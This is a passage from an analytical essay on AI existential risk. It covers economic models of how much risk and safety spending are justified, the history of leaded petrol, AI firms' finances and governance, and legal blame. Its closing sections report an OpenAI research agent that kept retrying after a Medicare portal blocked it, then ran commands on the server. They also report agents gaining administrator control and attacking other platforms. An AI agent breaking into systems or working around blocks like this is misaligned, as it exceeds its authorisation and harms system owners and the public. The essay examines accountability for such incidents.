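Longer lives can justify far more risk in the model than faster growth can. In a second version, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, the limit is 4.9 per cent when *γ* is 2 and 1.9 per cent when it is 3. Even infinite consumption, available at once, raises these limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent. But if AI brings 10 per cent growth and also halves the ordinary death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits rise to 29.0 and 26.5 per cent. In the model, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad, so a large enough fall in ordinary deaths can justify a large risk of extinction.

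Many people would reject that exchange because they think a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although each person's own risk is the same. Jones acknowledges this and notes that it could lower the limits. The effect of caring more about the distant future depends on whether AI reduces mortality. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, caring more cuts the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does nothing for health, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises above 90 per cent, because later generations would live longer too.

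Jones's model also assumes that society faces no risk of extinction if it never runs AI, which may make stopping look safer than it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise models with this feature. If dangerous technology already exists, further development can lower the total risk by producing protective inventions sooner and by making people rich enough to want more safety. They find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

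### Asteroids in place of Covid

In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones's paper on safety spending, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly more in safety, but doubts that Covid shows how much governments are willing to pay to prevent extinction. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Asteroid defence also protects everyone, and governments have already spent money on it.

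Chevalier calculates the value the United States has implicitly placed on an American life when deciding how much to spend on asteroids. The chance of an impact that might end civilisation is about 1 in 700,000 a year. An asteroid big enough to destroy a city arrives about once in 20,000 years, with a 2 per cent chance of hitting the United States, based on the country's share of the Earth's surface. The combined annual risk to the country is about 2.4 in a million, or 24 in a million over ten years. Chevalier guesses that American efforts have halved the ten-year risk, a cut of 12 in a million.

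Among 340 million people, a cut of that size prevents about 4,080 deaths on average. The United States spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025, which Chevalier rounds up to $3 billion. Dividing that by the deaths prevented gives about $735,000 per life. Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million, about ten times as much. It is lower than the usual $10 million because a person with 40 years to live today will have only 30 left when the risk arrives.

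The calculation is rough, as Chevalier says. It treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed all 340 million Americans. Leaving out the smaller asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still only a sixth of the benchmark. The guess that spending halved the risk matters more. If spending removed only a twentieth of the risk, the figure would be about $7.4 million, close to the benchmark. But Chevalier counts only ten years of protection and only American lives, and counting more of either would lower the figure.

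A low figure also doesn't show that an American life is worth only $0.75 million, because it measures what the government spent, and a government can spend little to protect lives it values highly. Chevalier suggests that people might regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. They might instead care a great deal but find very small probabilities hard to judge. Or governments might be free riding on protection that others pay for.

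American opinion supports the later explanations better than the first. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60 per cent of American adults gave asteroid defence top priority among NASA's tasks, and only 9 per cent thought NASA should not do it. Yet when Congress told NASA in 2005 to find at least 90 per cent of nearby asteroids 140 metres or more across by 2020, it provided no funding for the task, according to Dreier (2019) in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. By January 2019, NASA had found about 40 per cent of them.

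Congress has since become more generous. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* puts the 2026 allocation for NEO Surveyor, a telescope for finding asteroids, at $300 million, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested. Europe's main contribution is Hera, a spacecraft that costs about $398 million over several years and is on its way to inspect the asteroid that NASA struck in 2022. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and that other countries spend very little. This is consistent with free riding, though poorer countries also have less to spend.

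Chevalier's figure is worth taking seriously as evidence of what governments *will* spend on AI safety, but it doesn't settle what they *should* spend, since one could equally conclude that asteroid defence is underfunded. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending against catastrophes, even without the special weight some philosophers give to the far future.

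### Whether safety and pace are separate choices

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, showed in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* (2025) that both of Jones's models are cases of a single problem. Society takes an action that affects both the chance of a catastrophe and what life is like if the catastrophe does not happen. The action is *T*, the amount of AI, in one model and *x*, the spending on safety, in the other.

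Lashkari then asked whether anyone can choose *x* without also choosing *T*. Most of the proposals he considered for reducing AI risk would also affect development. If a regulator requires months of testing before a company may release a model, for example, the company pays for the tests and loses months of sales. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans goes further and says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI improvement dramatically. Jones himself listed slowing down as a possible safety strategy in his August 2025 slides.

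If slowing down is a form of safety spending, the 2025 model leaves out much of what people would give up. In that model, safety decisions do not affect how fast income grows. In reality, people who slowed down would also lose some of the growth and medical progress that made the risk attractive in the earlier model.

Jones's figures show how the two decisions can depend on each other. Surveyed AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent for the risk, depending on the question. Under the earlier model, with *γ* at 2 and no gain in health, society should not adopt AI at a risk of 5 per cent, because the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent. If safety spending could reduce the risk to 3 per cent at a modest cost, society should go ahead. So the decision to build depends on how well safety work succeeds, and safety work is worth paying for only if someone might build AI.

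Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the two choices together. A laboratory divides a limited but growing supply of computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and researching safety. A regulator wants to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe and to keep any delay within 12 months, so that a rival does not overtake. Whether the regulator can do both depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

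In Gan's main example, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Those inputs are judgements from the AI Futures Project. The most capable model's risk would be 57 times the monthly cap, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research, so the work takes about 17 months. The regulator has at most 30 months, the normal 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. It could therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the example assumes. The required productivity is probably somewhat higher, because the laboratory also needs computing power to develop its models.

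Delay helps in this model because computing power quadruples every year. A laboratory that normally devotes half its computing power to capability could spend a year on safety and then follow its original development path with only an eighth of its computing power. The rest would be free for more safety research or for customers. At the assumed productivity, the plan of this kind that takes the least value from customers begins with 7.5 months of safety research and reduces the value they receive over five years by about 4 per cent.

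Delay reduces the danger much less without safety research. Gan separates the danger of using a given AI model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of taking each step to a stronger one. Going slowly does not make the steps safer, and it keeps the existing models in use for longer. In Jones's 2024 economic model, by contrast, all the danger comes from running AI for longer, so stopping earlier always reduces it.

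### Changing the comparison and changing the model

Lashkari also suggested climate change as an alternative to Covid. Its trends are more predictable than those of AI, and its disasters are more concrete. The United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of its output on preventing climate change. Americans gave up 4 per cent for Covid, and the $300 million for the asteroid telescope is about a thousandth of 1 per cent. Someone could use these shares alone to defend almost any budget for AI safety.

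Accounting for the size of each risk removes much of the difference. Four per cent of $85,000 is $3,400 per person. If that sacrifice during Covid spared each American a 0.3 per cent chance of dying, it cost about $1.1 million per life saved. Nobody knows exactly how many deaths it prevented, but this figure is close to Chevalier's $0.75 million for asteroids, so replacing one comparison with the other changes the implied value of a life fairly little. Both figures are far below the $10 million that agencies use, so it matters more whether we rely on what people have spent or on the official value.

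In Jones's spending model, the answer to that question can determine whether society should spend anything. In the baseline, the first dollar of safety spending buys about three dollars' worth of protection. If a life is worth a tenth as much, as the asteroid budget implies, that dollar buys only about 30 cents' worth, and society should spend nothing. But if the risk is 5 per cent instead of 1, the best level of spending is 8.3 per cent of output, even at that lower value of a life. Comparisons with Covid and asteroids cannot establish the probability of an AI catastrophe or how far spending would reduce it.

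The 33 per cent gamble follows from the logarithmic utility, the growth rate and the assumed annual risk, and it shrinks to 4 per cent when *γ* rises to 2. It doesn't depend on a comparison with any other danger, so replacing Covid with asteroids or leaded petrol wouldn't change it.

A comparison can still influence which model someone uses. An asteroid has an obvious *x*, the cost of a telescope or a spacecraft, but no *T*, so someone who compares AI to an asteroid may calculate only the best safety budget. In Jones's baseline, society spends nearly a sixth of its output on safety for ten years and still faces two thirds of the original risk. Not building the dangerous systems would remove all of that risk, but society would lose whatever growth and longer life they would have brought. This might be better or much worse than spending on safety, but the two options can't be compared using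 a model that takes AI as given.

Both of Jones's models also imagine a society that decides as one, whereas rival developers each choose their own *T*.

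## Who gains if the danger grows

Nobody profits from an asteroid's approach, except perhaps telescope makers, who cannot bring it closer. But people usually benefit from the activity that creates a manufactured hazard. Owners take profits, workers earn wages, customers get something they want, and governments collect taxes or gain an advantage over rivals. None of them has to wish anyone harm. The makers of leaded petrol only wanted to sell fuel, but that gave them a reason not to find out how much harm the fuel did.

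### "Gift of God"

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault in combustion that limited their power. Other additives also worked, including ethyl alcohol. Kovarik (2005) argues in *ETHYL* that GM preferred lead because it would be more profitable. Treating a gallon cost a penny, and in 1923 Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated that with a fifth of the market GM could make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

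Scientists warned about the additive before it went on sale in February 1923. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, a chemistry professor wrote to the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but another objected that they might take a year and advised relying on the industry's data. When the Surgeon General asked the industry, Midgley replied that it had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

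GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the danger. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. By June 1924 the Bureau had to submit manuscripts to GM for comment. Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive, got the right to approve the manuscripts.

Of the 49 people who worked at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive, five died in late October 1924 and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in the liquid in front of reporters, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released its finding that the danger to the public was remote. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places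 banned the fuel anyway.

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, described the additive as an "apparent gift of God" that industrial progress required. The industry also maintained that the additive had no substitute. Kovarik shows that this was false and that Howard knew it. Four months after the conference, Howard wrote to GM's head of research that petrol blended with benzene resisted knocking at least as well as Ethyl's product.

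People involved with leaded petrol also used arguments that are now common in debates about AI. Irénée du Pont, whose chemical company made the additive, wanted his staff to treat the project "like a war order" because every day saved was a day's advantage over competitors. Emery Hayhurst, a public health expert who also consulted for Ethyl, privately sympathised with a colleague who wanted lead out of petrol altogether. But he thought society had to allow such hazards, under supervision, "if we are to survive among the nations".

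### Kehoe's rule

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted manufacturers to prove the fuel was harmless before they sold it widely. Robert Kehoe, a doctor working for the industry, told the conference that Ethyl would stop selling it as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion.

This principle, which the historian Alan Loeb named the Kehoe rule, strongly favoured Ethyl, though it sounds fair. Ethyl would keep its profits if leaded petrol turned out to be safe, and even if it turned out to be harmful, the company would keep what it had earned before anyone proved the harm, while the public absorbed the lead. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe’s Paradigm of “Show Me the Data”*, follows Loeb in concluding that both outcomes suited the company. Even on Midgley's early estimate, each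 year without proof was worth $36 million. Ethyl therefore gained from slow research, and the lead industry was soon funding nearly all the research.

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee compared 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities, and reported after seven months. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer and wider use might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to continue the research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the government left the research to the industry, which built Kehoe a laboratory and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati.

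Kehoe's research contained an error that suited its funders. To find out how much lead people carry naturally, he tested factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later Mexican villagers. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body. But Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, points out that the workers breathed the air of a lead plant and the villagers ate from dishes that contained lead. Kehoe's chemicals and instruments were contaminated too, so he could have reached the wrong answer honestly. The larger problem was that almost nobody else had the money to check his work.

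### Patterson's measurements and the end of leaded petrol

The geochemist Clair Patterson discovered the error while trying to measure the age of the Earth. He kept finding more lead in his samples than theory predicted, because lead from the surroundings was contaminating them. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, then measured lead in mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from the deep Pacific and dated layers of Greenland ice. Modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as ancient people, so the amount Kehoe called "normal" was merely typical of people in a polluted world.

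Patterson published his argument in 1965. By his own account, visitors from Ethyl tried to buy him out with research money. Afterwards the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew their contracts with him, and some trustees of his university tried to get him fired. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe said he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive, which was probably true because the industry had funded hardly anyone else.

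Patterson's evidence mattered, but it also helped that carmakers no longer needed lead. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants. GM planned to achieve these cuts with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. From 1975, most new American cars needed unleaded petrol, so an industry that had promoted leaded petrol now had a reason to want it gone.

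In November 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also set limits on lead in petrol to protect health. It expected the limits to cost less than a tenth of a cent per gallon (EPA, 1973). Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but lost in 1976, when the full appeals court held that the agency did not have to wait for proof of actual harm, the opposite of Kehoe's rule. New standards cut the lead allowed in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent from January 1986 (EPA, 1985), and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in January 1996 (EPA, 1996).

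In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. According to Needleman, it took two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) cites an estimate that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

### Doubt and alarm

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where American tobacco executives decided to say that more research was needed rather than dispute the findings about smoking directly. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies do the opposite, by publicising catastrophes that have not happened. Like O'Sullivan, he believes that this draws attention away from present harms and makes the developers look indispensable.

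The two industries' public statements do differ, but Kayser-Bril's evidence about the purpose and effects of that difference is weaker. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 extinction warning and praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds later. Within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act, though she may have had other reasons for that. He also cites the March 2023 call for a pause, which Elon Musk and other executives supported but did not follow. That call came from Tegmark's institute, not an AI company. Some technology leaders have also played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, which is hard to explain if such fear is an obvious way to sell AI.

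The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that Anthropic benefits commercially from warning about AI. Seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, the company raised $30 billion. The timing is weak evidence, because investors had probably begun negotiating such a large deal before the essay appeared. But the magazine has a good point that a company advertises itself when it warns investors that a technology is the most consequential in history and tells them that it is the responsible company.

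A warning of extinction could attract investors, though this may seem strange. In October 2026 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Amodei to ask how he could invite Americans to invest in a product he said might kill them. The letter also said that Amodei had put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 per cent, according to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026).

A small investor cannot reduce the risk that AI goes badly by refusing to buy shares. Suppose the shares will be worth *V* if AI goes well and nothing if it goes badly. A 25 per cent risk cuts their expected value to 0.75*V*. But if the warning also convinces investors that AI is more powerful than they had thought, *V* may rise, and a rise of more than a third would more than offset the risk. A frightening warning can therefore increase the value of the shares, whether or not the person giving it is sincere.

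When Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the warnings were mainly a pitch to investors, we would expect the filing to feature them prominently. Moreno's letter also shows that warnings can annoy politicians whose goodwill a company needs. Most likely, many of the people building AI are sincerely alarmed, and their alarm has so far not stopped them from raising a great deal of money.

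Sincerity is only partly reassuring, because people can come to believe what suits them. Howard recalled in 1960 that he and his colleagues had thought it obvious that people were always exposed to lead, and that this seemed to settle the matter. Amodei's belief that a careful company should stay in the race is similarly convenient for him.

As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the builders' motives do not settle whether AI is dangerous. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they point to worried people with no stake in the companies, such as Lina Khan. In 2023, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, she put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15 per cent. The history of lead supports their argument. Kehoe had a financial reason to call leaded petrol safe whether or not it was, so his assurances were poor evidence. But lead was toxic regardless of his motives, and Patterson's measurements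 showed people how much of it was in their bodies.

### What the developers earn and who controls them

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026). In November it raised more than $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares opened 34 per cent higher the next day.

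OpenAI is still private. In the same month it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November, but *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue had barely grown in two months and that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. Staff have also gained. The New Republic reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, an average of about $11 million each.

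These companies earn money from useful models, not from danger itself. Every litre of leaded petrol released lead, but another million customers for an existing chatbot may add nothing to the risk of extinction. Sales are connected to that risk through the next model, which revenue and investment help pay for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about 20 years of revenue, so the company will struggle to meet them unless it keeps growing fast.

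Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Good described this process, and many people who fear superintelligence fear it most. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's business plan depends on one of the most dangerous things the company could do.

Ordinary shareholders will have little say in whether Anthropic goes ahead. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November to update the October version, the company describes two bodies with most of the power:

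- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

Neither the Trust's shares nor the founders' special share pays out profits. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

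Under this arrangement, investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders. This makes it easier for the company to turn down profitable but dangerous work, and a decision like its six-week training delay does not need investors' approval. It also means that investors could not force the company to stop if they wanted it to. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which looks to him more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. People outside the company would bear nearly all of the harm in a catastrophe, but they can influence the company only through governments, customers' choices and public pressure.

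### Where leaded petrol is a poor guide

Leaded petrol had modest benefits that other fuels could provide. Kovarik cites a 1996 World Bank estimate that the health savings from removing the lead were more than ten times the cost of switching. AI might help cure diseases, and in Jones's model a large enough gain in life expectancy can justify a considerable risk. Someone who treats AI as another leaded petrol may therefore overlook people who would die because a treatment came late.

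Howard's 1925 claim that there was no safer alternative to leaded petrol was false, which is a reason to check any similar claim. With AI, it is less clear whether a safer alternative exists. Specialised systems, such as those that study proteins, may provide some of the medical benefits without a general superintelligence, but nobody knows how many.

AI developers also have a much stronger reason for caution than Ethyl's managers had, because an extinction would kill the heads and owners of AI companies along with everyone else. The makers of leaded petrol escaped most of the harm they caused. Their factory workers suffered the worst poisoning, and children everywhere were especially vulnerable to the exhaust.

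Sharing the danger may still not make developers cautious enough. Suppose an AI system has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The founder of the company that builds it and a farmer in Peru run the same risk, but if all goes well the founder may gain billions of dollars and a place in history, while the farmer may gain better medicine. The founder could reasonably accept a risk that the farmer would refuse. For lesser harms, such as lost jobs or AI-assisted fraud, developers may not share the danger at all, which puts them much closer to the companies that sold leaded petrol.

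## Who is to blame

Survivors of an asteroid impact could blame nobody for the asteroid itself, but they could blame a legislature that refused to pay for telescopes or officials who withheld an alarming forecast. Survivors of a human-caused disaster can make the same complaints about preparation and response, and can also ask who caused it. The answer affects how angry they are, as the experiments on human-caused harm found, and often determines who has to pay compensation.

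### Acts of God

English and American courts call an event an act of God when natural forces alone caused it and nobody could have foreseen it or guarded against it with reasonable care. A defendant who proves this usually owes nothing. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), extraordinary rain burst the banks of artificial lakes on an English estate and swept away four bridges. The owner was not held liable because the jury found that the rain was exceptional and that she had not been careless.

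The excuse has limits. The Scottish town of Greenock diverted a stream to make a paddling pool, and in a heavy storm the water ran into the streets and damaged railway property. In 1917 the House of Lords held the town liable, because anyone who blocks a natural channel has to provide for exceptional as well as ordinary rain. In 1945 the geographer Gilbert White wrote that floods are acts of God "but flood losses are largely acts of man", anticipating the argument that disasters are not natural. *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011) quotes this line in a discussion of Beck's work.

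The Fukushima nuclear accident tested whether the excuse applies to a modern technology. Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident whether or not it was careless, except after a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character. The tsunami of March 2011 killed about 18,000 people, yet the government would not apply the exception to the company that ran the plant. Courts have disagreed, however, about whether the company's executives were personally to blame. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for ignoring a forecast of large tsunamis, but in 2025 an appeal court reversed the decision because it thought they could not have foreseen the danger.

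The act of God defence covers natural events that nobody could have foreseen. An AI developer would have trouble using it, because a model is not a natural force, but the developer could still say that nobody foresaw what the model did.

### Many authors and disputed evidence

Giddens takes the phrase "organised irresponsibility" from Beck and explains it by separating several meanings of "responsible". A person may be the author of an event, may behave accountably, or may be liable for the damage. In organised irresponsibility, a risk has authors but nobody is held to account for it. Giddens thinks this happens partly because people disagree about how harmful a product is, how much proof is enough and who should decide on compensation.

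Ordinary rules of evidence can produce this result without any dishonesty. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people in a town would get a disease anyway, and smoke from local factories raises the number to 15. The factories have caused a third of the cases. But a civil court normally asks whether the smoke more likely than not caused a particular patient's illness, and for each patient the chance is only one in three. All 15 patients can lose their cases, even if everybody accepts the statistics. Each factory can also blame the smoke on the others.

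People still assign blame in such cases, and they can blame the wrong person. Beck recalled that people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often held injured factory workers responsible for their own accidents, much as Midgley later blamed careless workers for the lead poisonings in New Jersey. Giddens adds that where people no longer agree on who is responsible for what, they may sue one another over almost anything.

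An AI accident can easily involve as many responsible parties as the smoke. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, a customer gives it an instruction, and a website's owner may have left a flaw that the AI finds.

### Scaremongering and cover-up

Giddens argues that people who warn of an uncertain danger have to make a fuss, because otherwise nobody will act. They face accusations of scaremongering if the danger turns out to be small, and people who wrongly reassure the public face accusations of a cover-up. A warning that works can look like a false alarm afterwards. If a government frightens people into safer sex and AIDS spreads less than expected as a result, the public may wonder whether the warning was needed.

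BSE, the cattle disease that Giddens used as an example, supports both charges. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, but that their campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. That same year, some researchers thought the eventual deaths might exceed 100,000, but the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

Giddens connects this dilemma with manufactured risk, but an earthquake can also produce it. In early 2009, during months of tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, the authorities reported a technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, for spreading alarm. He had based his predictions on radon gas, a method most seismologists rejected. A senior official told residents there was no danger. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012, but an appeal court cleared the scientists two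 years later. The dilemma therefore seems to depend more on how uncertain a threat is than on whether people created it. Astronomers tracking an asteroid mostly avoid the dilemma because others can check the orbit.

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction already face accusations of scaremongering. If developers slow down and no catastrophe follows, nobody will know for certain whether the slowdown prevented one.

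### One pandemic, two possible causes

Covid-19 has killed more than seven million people by official counts. Those deaths are equally bad whether the pandemic began in a market or a laboratory, but its origin affects who is to blame. If the virus passed naturally from animals, people can blame wildlife traders and the officials who failed to police them. If it escaped from a laboratory, they can blame the researchers, their safety inspectors and the agencies that funded the work, some of which may be American. Officials who were slow to report the outbreak or respond to it deserve the same criticism in either case.

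The origin of COVID-19 is still an open question. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not shared genetic sequences from early patients or enough information about Wuhan's markets and laboratories.

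American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. The FBI favours a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA favour one with low confidence. In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies leaned towards natural exposure. The White House has presented a laboratory leak as the true origin since April 2025. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a survey of 168 experts in 2024. On average, they put the chance of a natural origin at 77 per cent and of a research accident at 21 per cent.

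The American state of Missouri sued China over the pandemic. A federal appeals court threw out its claims that China had caused the pandemic and covered it up, because foreign states are generally immune from such suits, but allowed a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. In March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri more than $24 billion on that claim. China took no part in the case and is unlikely to pay. The successful claim was about China's response to the pandemic rather than its cause, and people can make that kind of complaint about any natural disaster.

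The origin of this pandemic matters less for prevention than people might expect from the argument over it. Animal markets and laboratories could each start the next pandemic, so governments have reason to make both safer.

### The Medicare portal

At about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. An agent is an AI model that carries out a series of actions by itself, and OpenAI's researchers had asked this one to look into public spending on medicine. The model was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament.

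The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the portal had blocked the agent repeatedly and that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

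OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. After its agents attacked several platforms in July, the company reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australians 29 days later, on 10 September, by writing to an address where members of the public report security flaws.

The Australian government was not especially quick either. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the email in a daily inbox check about a day and a half after it arrived, and spent the next few days confirming the flaw. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after complaining to Sam Altman about the delay and the choice of mailbox.

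The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the incident relatively minor but unacceptable. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute the company and hold its officers accountable, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). He said OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

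A prosecutor would have a difficult case because the likely offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, requires intention or knowledge. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, explained that an agent has no legal personality and so can have neither. The prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI had the intention or knowledge, although the agent did something its operator had not directed. This is a small and fairly simple case of organised irresponsibility. Everybody knows which company ran the agent, but it is still unclear whether anyone committed a crime.

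In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) adds that officials will look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if somebody acting for it pays the bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI could avoid Hattie's difficulty, because the prosecutor would not need to prove intent.

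None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review created no new duty to report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. The government did not publish the review's findings, so Australians cannot easily judge how far their agencies were at fault.

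### Rogue agents and rogue traders

Albanese's office called the culprit "a rogue AI agent", while OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". Both descriptions may be accurate, but they focus on the agent rather than the people who gave it a task, internet access and fewer safeguards than usual.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about the attack on Hugging Face in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour rather than managers' decisions risk building the company's defence for it. They say that on 26 May OpenAI staff saw an agent using the internet in forbidden ways and did not shut it down. In early July, after agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system, the company applied partial fixes and restarted the tests, and the Hugging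 Face break-in began within days.

The May warning came more than three weeks before the Medicare breach. It may have involved a different model, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent misusing the internet.

The journalist Higgins (2026) goes further in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, writing that AI cannot take independent actions at all, and that OpenAI's agents do not seem to have been restricted from hacking outside servers. The point about restrictions is useful, but the claim about independent action is probably wrong in the sense that matters, because nobody at OpenAI chose the Medicare portal or worked out how to get in. An engineer who ignored this would miss the main safety problem, which is that a harmless request led to a break-in.

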